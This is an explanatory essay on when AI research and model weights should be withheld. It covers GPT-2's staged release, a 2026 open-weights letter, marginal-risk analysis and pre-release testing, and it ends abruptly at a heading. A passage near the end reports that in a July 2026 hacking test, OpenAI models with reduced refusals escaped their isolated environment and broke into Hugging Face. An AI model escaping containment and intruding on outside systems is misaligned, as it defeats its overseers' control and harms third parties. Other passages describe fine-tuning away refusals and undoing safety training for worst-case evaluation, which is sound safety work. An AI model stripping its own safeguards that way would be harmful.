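# When AI research should be withheld, and from whom

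## What can be shared, and how the question arose

Artificial intelligence research is unusually open. Researchers post their papers online for anyone to read, often before a journal has reviewed them, and many also post their code. Some companies give away working models. But a tool that finds flaws in software is as useful to a thief as to the software's owner, and a hostile government can read a published method as easily as a university can. Since the late 2010s, researchers, companies and governments have disagreed about whether to withhold some of this work, and from whom. A developer can, for example, refuse a model to the public and still let a bank's security team use it.

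Nearly all of the dispute concerns machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor, limit or end each person's use.

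### What a project can share

An AI project can share at least six things, and a recipient gets something different from each.

| What the developer shares | What a recipient can do with it | Can the developer undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement of a result | Learn that the thing is possible and decide whether to pursue it | No, if the claim is true |
| Method | Rebuild the result, given skill, data and computing power | No |
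| Code | Rebuild it with less skill, still given data and computing power | Only by deleting the original; copies remain |
| Training data | Train another model, or search the data for errors and private material | Only by deleting the original; copies remain |
| Weights | Run the model at once, retrain it, try to remove its safeguards | No |
| Access to a hosted model | Send requests and keep the answers, within the developer's limits | Yes, for future use |

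(Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests or monitoring use.)

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) arranges part of this list on a scale, from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode, to source code with trained models and tutorials. The further along the scale a developer goes, the less skill and computing power others need to reproduce the capability. Developers often stop partway. They may publish a learning algorithm's code without the hyperparameters, the settings that make it work well, or describe a whole system except for one step in preparing the data. Training is the expensive part of building a large model, so receiving the weights saves far more than receiving the code.

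Hosted access is the only item on the list that a developer can withdraw after release. The provider can also limit the speed of use, which makes some large-scale abuse uneconomic, and set terms that give it legal recourse. But users keep the answers they already have, and some will have used them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Hosted access also prevents users, including well-meaning researchers, from examining the inside of the model.

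### 722 manuscripts and no model

A developer can announce a result with its proof or without it, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did both in September 2026. On 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it published an internal model's proof about the equations of fluid motion, together with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it added that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not say which ones, and for two weeks mathematicians had only the announcement. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, some complained that they could hardly assess claims without proofs.

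OpenAI released the papers on 6 October, when its post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* pointed readers to a public repository. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the repository held 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI also shared Lean versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing power used, but not the prompts or the model itself. The company said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date, and on 29 November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described it as not public.

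A mathematician can read the proofs in such a release, check them and build on them, which is most of what anyone wants from a theorem. But she cannot give the model a problem of her own or test the company's account of how it got the results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and nobody can repeat that without the prompts and the model. The release also gives little indication of how often the model succeeds, because it lists only the problems the model solved. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted OpenAI to publish the problems it had failed to solve as well, Infobae reported.

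OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Under the repository's rules, a correction becomes a new version and the old version stays public. This is good practice for a faulty proof, because readers only need a warning that it is wrong. It would achieve nothing for a document that was dangerous because its contents worked, since anyone could still use the old version.

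Three weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous problem in mathematical physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while five outside physicists examined it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct. Misuse was not a factor. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the committee had published about a million lines of Lean but not the proof in ordinary language, which its members did not claim to understand fully. Outsiders could now check that the theorem held, but they had no readable explanation of why.

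### Why openness became the norm

Machine learning researchers fought for open publication well before anyone worried much about misuse. In 2001, some forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned over its publisher's charges for access and backed a free competitor. In 2018, thousands of researchers pledged to boycott a new subscription journal for the field announced by the publisher of *Nature*. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites that backlash, leading conferences' move towards open peer review, and their demands for code and data as evidence of how strong the norm of openness had become.

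Researchers share their work for practical reasons. A researcher who can download a colleague's code can continue from where the colleague stopped. Theoretical advances reach applications quickly, and groups with little money benefit too. Outsiders can also find mistakes, which matters in a field where a small change in settings can produce or eliminate a result.

In practice, few laboratories always publish a system that a stranger could run, as Whittlestone and Ovadya point out, and many papers lack the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication. Brundage and colleagues noted that AI researchers who held results back usually did so to protect intellectual property, for instance to stop a competitor from beating them to the next paper. Researchers were therefore already choosing what to release and to whom, and security would be a new reason for doing so.

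### The question in 2018

The report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. They surveyed how criminals and governments might use AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda, and then asked whether researchers should sometimes "abstain from or merely delay publishing of some findings" for security reasons. There was a precedent in computer security, where people who discover a flaw in important software commonly tell its maker first and publish once the maker has had time to fix it.

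They listed four options for further study. One was pre-publication risk assessment, which means working out what would happen if a capability became widely available and using that to decide how much to publish. Their example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would be very useful to fraudsters but would also help people who test an organisation's defences. They imagined institutions that could hold a paper back until protections existed, while the researchers kept the credit for being first. They also wondered whether all this was premature, given how little anyone knew about which research mattered for security.

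Central access licensing was an earlier name for the hosted model, in which customers use a capability on a provider's machines and never receive the code. The doubt was whether it would last, since cheaper computing and wider expertise would let more people build the same thing themselves. Some of the workshop's participants had a different worry, that concentrating AI in a few organisations was the biggest threat.

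The next option is sharing among trusted organisations. A group with good security and agreed ethical standards would pass sensitive results among its members, perhaps with random inspections. Companies already share information about cyberattacks this way. The members would publish results if they concluded that wider release would do no harm.

The last option was to borrow norms from other dual-use fields, whose products serve both peaceful and harmful ends, such as biotechnology and cryptography. Brundage and colleagues treated cryptography mostly as a warning. Like AI, it consists of algorithms that run on ordinary hardware and have many legitimate uses, and governments had run into difficulties when they tried to control it through export rules. The researchers advised avoiding that path, or at least taking it "very cautiously".

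The authors did not recommend any of the four as a solution. They said they wanted to start a discussion of whether and when the case against sharing might outweigh the case for it. They insisted only that whoever restricts publication should give the reasons in public, because a company could otherwise pass off commercial secrecy as concern about misuse.

### GPT-2, the first public test

A year later OpenAI tried it with GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that predicts the next word and can therefore continue almost any text. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 and released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, and the training data and code. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online,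 fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

OpenAI then began a staged release, publishing the model in steps with checks in between. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, it gave several university groups early access to larger versions under agreement, so that they could study how people might misuse the model's text and how to detect it.

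Some researchers supported the decision, or at least welcomed the conversation it started, but many prominent ones openly criticized it. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way of creating hype. The charge of futility gained some support in August 2019, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, released their own full-size model, which they had built from OpenAI's published description.

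When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a study by its partners at Cornell University, readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. Other partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on without other evidence.

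These findings did not settle whether the delay had prevented misuse. The lack of visible misuse could mean that GPT-2 had been harmless from the start, or that nine months of delay and publicity had put people on their guard. No equivalent model had been released in full in February for comparison. The episode did establish that a developer could release a model in stages and learn something between them.

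Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote while the staged release was still under way, and tried to explain why researchers had split so badly. They suspected that differing values explained only part of the split, and that differing beliefs about specific questions explained much of the rest. People disagree about whether misuse is a worse danger than a few rich laboratories controlling the technology, and about whether restriction works when another group may publish the same thing anyway. They also disagree about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, which affects whether it is worth practising restraint on systems that do not need it. Whittlestone and Ovadya also divided "release" into content, timing and distribution. OpenAI mainly adjusted the timing of GPT-2's release. For the 722 manuscripts it adjusted the content, giving the proofs to everyone but the model to nobody outside OpenAI.

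### Three ideas behind the dispute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A correction can repair some of the damage from a false rumour, but it can't undo the spread of a dangerous recipe that works. The GPT-2 paper posed a mild hazard of this kind even without the model's weights, because it showed other laboratories that a larger model of the same design wrote better.

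Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and knowledge. Propagandists could already write fake news in 2019, so GPT-2's marginal risk depended on how much cheaper or more plentiful it would make fake news. Marginal risk also depends on the date of release. Once Gokaslan and Cohen had put their copy of GPT-2 online, OpenAI's release of its own model added less risk than it would have in February.

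A developer who withholds too much research can publish it later, losing whatever good it would have done in the meantime, but one who releases too much can't take it back. This is a reason for caution only where the possible harm is severe, because nearly all publication is irreversible and nearly all of it is harmless.

### Five positions and four questions

Five positions have formed around these ideas. The first is that open release should be the default, and anyone who wants a restriction should have to show what harm the release would add. A second group would make release depend on tests of what malicious users could do with a model. A third group supports trusted access, in which vetted users come first. Network defenders, for example, would get capabilities that the public gets later or not at all. This approach builds on structured access, which lets people use a model through an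 interface without receiving the weights. A fourth group would leave some research unpublished because the paper itself could be dangerous. A fifth would share research at home and with allies but exclude rival states. Someone might combine these positions, for example by supporting tests for every powerful model, open release for those that pass and trusted access for the rest.

Four questions divide them. Does a release help attackers or defenders more? This offence-defence balance may differ between software flaws and pathogens. How much time does withholding gain? For models, the usual measure is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. If the lag is short, secrecy achieves little unless defenders can use those months. Do safeguards still work after the weights are released, when anyone who has them can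 retrain the model? What justifies excluding a recipient, and who should decide?

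## The case for open release as the default

People who want openness as the default argue that a developer should release its work unless someone can show what harm the release would add, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a restriction. They think openness has considerable measurable benefits and that its critics have seldom measured the harm they attribute to it.

### The letter of July 2026

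In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On 24 July a group of 25 companies and organisations, led by Nvidia and Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), published a letter opposing such restrictions.

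Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights with open-source software, which anyone may read and change and which supports most of the internet. The signatories argue that start-ups and universities could build on a capable model without training one or paying top prices for every task, and that customers could keep control of their data and avoid being stuck with one supplier. They also argue that many outsiders could look for flaws in open models, whereas relying on a handful of closed ones would leave society with "single points of failure". They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared training data and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique, which was the only part of the letter that surprised Willison (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

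The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once the weights are released, the developer can't control them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign. Its head, Dario Amodei, replied that broad access might just as easily favour attackers.

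Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were also among the first 25 signatories. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

Many of the letter's signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so wider use of them brings it more customers. Replit, which sells services built on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones. OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models a company can offer, as Forlini suggests. Meta's open Llama models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*. The letter also doesn't commit anyone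 to releasing anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best models closed. The signatories may still be right, but the letter contains no figures and cites no studies, so evidence for their position has to come from elsewhere.

### Research that needs the weights

Most academic laboratories lack the computing power to train a large model from scratch, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), so they study models that others have trained. Whether they need the weights depends on what they want to find out. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines the different cases.

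Some research needs only a hosted model. A mathematician who asks one for a proof can check it without knowing how the model found it. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task at all. Hosted models become a problem when researchers want to make general claims about how a model behaves.

Providers change hosted models, sometimes without announcing it. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, performance on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60%. OpenAI has since retired both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A hosted model is also combined with other software, such as hidden instructions, filters and web search, and an outsider can't tell which part produced a given answer. Users see only text, not the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Most methods of estimating a model's confidence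 rely on those probabilities, and a doctor would want such an estimate if a model suggested a diagnosis. Asking the model to state a probability in words doesn't solve this, because the model has no access to the probabilities it assigns.

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can avoid all of these problems. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, and some also need the training data or code. But a provider could solve many of the other problems without releasing weights, by keeping old versions available and offering the language model on its own. Part of this argument is therefore an objection to how companies run hosted access. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that let users specify an exact version and guaranteed continued access to it.

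Some safety research depends on access to model weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists one study which found that a little retraining can undo a model's safety training, and another that used open models to develop attacks that also worked on closed ones. Companies with closed models learned of a weakness from the second study, and attackers presumably did too.

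Scientists in other fields also rely on open weights. According to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers, the large general-purpose models that scientists adopt are overwhelmingly open-weight. Researchers customised the open models in 40% of cases and the closed ones in 18%. These figures don't show how much research would have gone undone without open models, since some researchers would presumably have paid for a closed one.

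### Mice, genes and LLaMA

To measure what openness adds, one needs a case where access changed for some materials and not for others. Biology offers two good ones.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents covering two kinds of genetically engineered mice and set strict terms for academics who wanted to use them. Late in the decade it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to give academics free licences, drop its claims on their later discoveries and make the mice available through a non-profit repository. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) treated the change as a natural experiment.

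A 2008 draft of *Of Mice and Academics* compares changes in citations to more than 2,000 papers, each the first to describe a particular type of mouse. About a tenth of the papers were on mice that the agreements had opened up. Citations to these papers rose relative to the rest, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used more keywords that were new to that mouse. In the published version, Murray and colleagues add that scientists did not create fewer new mice afterwards. This matters because the usual defence of exclusive rights is that people won't invent without them.

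In the second case, the private company Celera sequenced some human genes first and held them as its intellectual property for up to two years, until the public Human Genome Project sequenced them again. Williams estimated in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 per cent.

The evidence from AI itself is weaker. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) examines language-model researchers' activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023. Their activity dropped in the week of the release and then picked up. The study concludes that open release can stimulate research, but explicitly makes no strong causal claim. GPT-4 came out within weeks of LLaMA, which alone could have changed what people were working on.

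The biological studies are much better evidence that restriction has drawbacks. But DuPont and Celera restricted access to protect their property, and nobody thought the mice were dangerous. Openness brought in newcomers with uses the inventors hadn't thought of, which was a clear benefit for research with laboratory mice. If a tool can also write malicious software, some of the newcomers are people who would misuse it, and neither study shows how to weigh them against the others.

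### What open models do to prices

Once weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model to customers, and competition drives the price close to the cost of the computing. These low prices are largely why Chinese open models win business, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) measured the price gap between open and closed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that handled just under 1% of the trade in language-model output. Closed models cost six times as much on average and performed only modestly better. Customers still bought about 80% of their output from closed models, which took over 95% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue then simulated moving customers from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better on standard tests. Extrapolated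 to the whole market, the estimated saving for 2025 was $24.8 billion, with other extrapolation methods giving $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

That is money customers could have saved but didn't. Nagle and Yue also ran the simulation in reverse, moving existing users of open models to closed ones, and estimated the value of open models in actual use at between $350 million and $1.23 billion. They acknowledge that customers who stayed with closed models may also have had reasons that test scores don't capture, such as trust or the cost of switching. They also left out customised models and any knowledge that spreads from open ones, so their estimates may understate the benefits. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter.

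Use of open models may have grown since. Krikorian (2026) writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that they account for about a third of the world's AI work and 4% of the money. He is the technology chief of Mozilla, another signatory, and the figures come from Mozilla's own report.

Entering the business of training models is expensive even when copies of existing models are cheap. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that training the Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million in rented computing power at early 2024 prices. They also doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

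### Control over one's own tools

The provider of a hosted model can raise its price, alter it or withdraw it, and a government can make the provider do so. Forlini writes that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns. Hindustan Times warns that if a country depends on one foreign supplier, another government can switch off its AI overnight. A country can avoid that risk by running an openly released model on its own machines.

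Some countries have already adapted open models from abroad. Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding, was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026. It turned out to be an adaptation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is adapted from Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* treats such cases as a source of influence for Beijing. Open models seem to give Beijing influence and also give the countries that adapt them some independence. Japan and Singapore can keep the versions they have for as long as they like, but they depend on Chinese companies for better ones.

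For individuals, the argument is about privacy and access. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes it in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (*Journal of Democracy*, November 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends her plans to a company, which can read them. A government can also demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. Hosted services also generally require a credit card from a bank the provider trusts, which excludes billions of people. She avoids these problems if she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop.

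Gladstein admits that the technology isn't ready. Models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. The strongest open models are far too big for a laptop (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters), so most people would have to run them on rented servers and trust the servers' owners. The secret police can also download the same weights, which is a problem for Gladstein's argument. But he thinks authoritarian states already use AI for surveillance and censorship, and that activists can't resist them without AI of their own.

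### Many eyes and few owners

The case for outside scrutiny comes from open-source software, where strangers find bugs that the developers missed. With open weights, auditors and journalists can test a model without its maker's permission. But the weights reveal little about the training data or the labour behind the model, as Kapoor and colleagues note, and nothing about how people use it. When a stranger finds a bug in a web browser, the maker issues a fix and users install it because the bug threatens them, whereas a fraudster has no reason to install a fix that stops an open model from helping with fraud.

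The worry about power is that a few companies would decide what everyone's AI will and won't do. Some participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop already considered this the biggest danger. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that few organisations had the data and computing power for advanced research, and that private laboratories had commercial reasons to publish less. In its view, a culture of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish anyway. If a respected laboratory broke with that culture, others might follow, and a collaborative field could turn into an arms race between corporations.

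EFF also objected to how OpenAI withheld the model. The company had shown the full model to a few journalists and published a bulleted list of risks, but no proper risk assessment that outsiders could examine. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it. EFF pointed out that no company could issue a patch for fake news, and OpenAI had given no date for a full release. OpenAI went on to release the full model within nine months, and its partners used some of that time to study detection, so the delay resembled responsible disclosure more than EFF had expected. EFF wanted academics to have the full model and a wider group of experts to take part in such decisions, but it did not ask for immediate public release.

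Kapoor and colleagues add a technical reason to avoid relying on a few models. In 2018, the Meltdown and Spectre security flaws put a huge number of computers at risk at once because so many used Intel or ARM-based processors. If thousands of services run on one AI model, they may all fail in the same way. Open weights make it easier for services to run different models, though services that all use the same open model would still share its flaws.

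Critics on the left think the letter's signatories talk about sharing power without giving up much of their own. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that customisable models will spread through the economy while a few companies go on owning the most powerful systems and the infrastructure behind them. This is a fair objection to relying on open weights alone, but it isn't a reason to withhold them. In *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world*, Nageswaran wants action on the dangers but still counts the spread of power away from a handful of firms as a real benefit.

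### Measuring the added harm

Open release could still do enough damage to outweigh these benefits. By 2024 researchers had published many warnings about what criminals might do with open models. Kapoor and colleagues examined the marginal risk of open release, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models or older tools such as web search. Several of them worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so it matters that they described their method in enough detail for others to use it.

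The method has six steps, adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats. It was applied to Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a scammer sends a particular person a message designed to win their trust.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Hazell did this clearly. A scammer with little skill plans the campaign and gets a language model to write the emails.
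2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. People fell for personalised scams long before language models could write them. Hazell described some successful ones but did not estimate the damage they do overall, so the study earned partial credit.
3. Examine the existing defences. Email services filter out suspicious messages and operating systems have protections of their own. Hazell discussed some defences briefly, with little analysis of how well they work, and Kapoor and colleagues marked this step as missing.
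4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Suppose an open model writes a thousand tailored emails in an hour. If the filters stop them as they would stop a human's, or if writing was never what held scammers back, the release has added little. If more emails get through, it has added something, and one should then check whether a closed model would have written them too. Hazell had no evidence that open models help scammers get past the filters.
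5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. AI can also detect phishing, and Hazell discussed this, but without working out whether the existing protections were so weak that anyone needed new ones. This was another partial mark.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. To conclude that open models make phishing worse, one has to assume, for example, that current filters will fail. Hazell did not spell out such assumptions or consider how they might be wrong.

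Hazell could still be right about phishing. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't by itself establish that open models add risk. They assessed seven studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found all but the one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material incomplete. The sample was small and they had chosen the studies themselves, but the gaps were basic. A paper on biological weapons, for example, made no comparison with what an attacker could find on the internet.

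The authors also applied the method to two dangers themselves. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for it, closed models could do it too, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open ones. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, so the method can count against openness when the evidence supports that. Users had retrained open image models to depict particular people, the models could run on a phone, and there were known victims.

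### Perhaps the models were just too weak

There was little evidence of added risk in early 2024, but open models were also weak then. A language model that can barely write a working program won't cause a wave of cyberattacks, and the absence of one isn't evidence that its successors will be safe. On this view, Kapoor and colleagues measured the weakness of open models at the time and mistook it for evidence about openness.

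They had anticipated some of this, expecting the risk to change as models improved. They said their verdict on software flaws would hold only if defenders kept better access to the best tools and invested in using them, and if more capable models did not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Later sections examine whether the verdict still holds for the models of 2026.

Supporters of openness can also reply that "future models may be dangerous" is true at the time of every release. If that were enough to justify withholding, no model would ever be released, and society would keep suffering the kind of loss that Williams measured for genes to avoid a harm that nobody had specified. Someone who expects a stronger model to be dangerous should say which attack it would make possible and what currently prevents that attack. Kapoor and colleagues accept speculative scenarios but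 ask for a reason to think they help us understand real attacks.

The reply works better against vague fears than specific ones, because if people learn of a harm only after release, it is too late to withhold the model. Each open model also becomes part of the existing risk against which the next is judged, so a series of releases could add a great deal of danger even if no single one added much. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing a new model with the tools of several years ago as well as last month's, which the framework allows. But someone has to apply the six steps to the specific model before its weights are released. Even then, the framework offers no rule for how much added risk is too much, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

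## The case for testing before release

Some people think developers should test each powerful model for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release it. They consider it a mistake to favour openness or closure in general. They differ from supporters of open release mainly over who has to act first. Supporters of open release want critics to show that a model would add harm, while supporters of testing want the developer to look for the harm while it can still withhold the weights.

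### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a version of this view in a statement on the company's website on 27 July 2026, three days after Nvidia's letter. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, since few attackers are legitimate American businesses.

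He worries that people might use more capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models might have alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He wrote that open weights may increase these dangers, but he wants tests to establish whether they do. He proposes mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testing "would need to be global" to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least to prevent biological weapons, since that would be in its own interest. In the statement, he also asks for tighter controls on chips and distillation, mostly out of concern about authoritarian states.

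Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to want limits on open-weight ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

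A testing rule could help Anthropic too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team can. The firm considers the exemption for small developers a genuine attempt to address this, but it doesn't think AI laboratories should set the thresholds alone. It also thinks a rule based on capability is easier to justify in law than one based on openness, because regulators generally look at foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm.

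### How such a rule works

A developer or regulator first chooses a capability threshold, a level of ability above which releasing a model would be too dangerous without further protection. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the level called High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

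The developer then tests the most dangerous version of the model that an adversary could plausibly produce. Testing only the version meant for release can badly understate the danger. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored about zero on one test of biological knowledge because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing and to use its knowledge better, it scored higher than human experts. Anyone who downloads a model can try the same thing, so the tester has to act as an adversary would and decide how much skill and money to assume.

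The next step is to compare the result with what people can already get. The difference is the marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues wanted critics to measure. The developer can then release, delay or withhold the model. A delay makes sense if somebody can use the time, for example to fix software that the model could attack.

The same threshold can lead to different decisions for open and hosted models, because a developer keeps control only of the hosted ones after release. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model, as High capability in biology but still released it in July 2025.

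### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI applied a rule of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an adversary could bring the larger of the two models to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

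In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain how OpenAI tested how dangerous an open-weight model could become. They imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training equipment and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars, who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as this adversary might, teaching it to stop refusing dangerous requests and training it further on biology and on hacking exercises, using OpenAI's best methods. They kept the resulting models private.

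Refusals almost disappeared, with no loss of general ability. The model improved considerably in biology, partly because it now answered and partly because it had got better at the tasks, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. On OpenAI's biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run a separate set of tests, on which the two models were about equal on average.

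The extra training barely helped with hacking. In simulated networks, where a model has to complete a series of steps to carry out an attack, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most of gpt-oss's mistakes were general, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

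OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High capability threshold. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI released gpt-oss, although Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to everyone.

The study is much more informative than a count of refusals, but it has weaknesses. The researchers had little training data, used simple tools and gave the model no practice on real, undiscovered software flaws, so a more inventive adversary might have got further. They also did not modify the rival open models, as an adversary could. This makes those models look weaker and exaggerates what gpt-oss would add, so the error is on the side of caution. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio helped with biology.

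Wallace and colleagues also worried that small additions to risk could accumulate over a series of releases, so they wanted developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well. They thought even small open models might reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. OpenAI would then need to prevent users from retraining a model for harmful tasks or keep the weights private.

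Testing a model in its worst state also means building something dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced refusals escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. A rule about release can't prevent harm during testing, so the tester needs a secure place to run the test.

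### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

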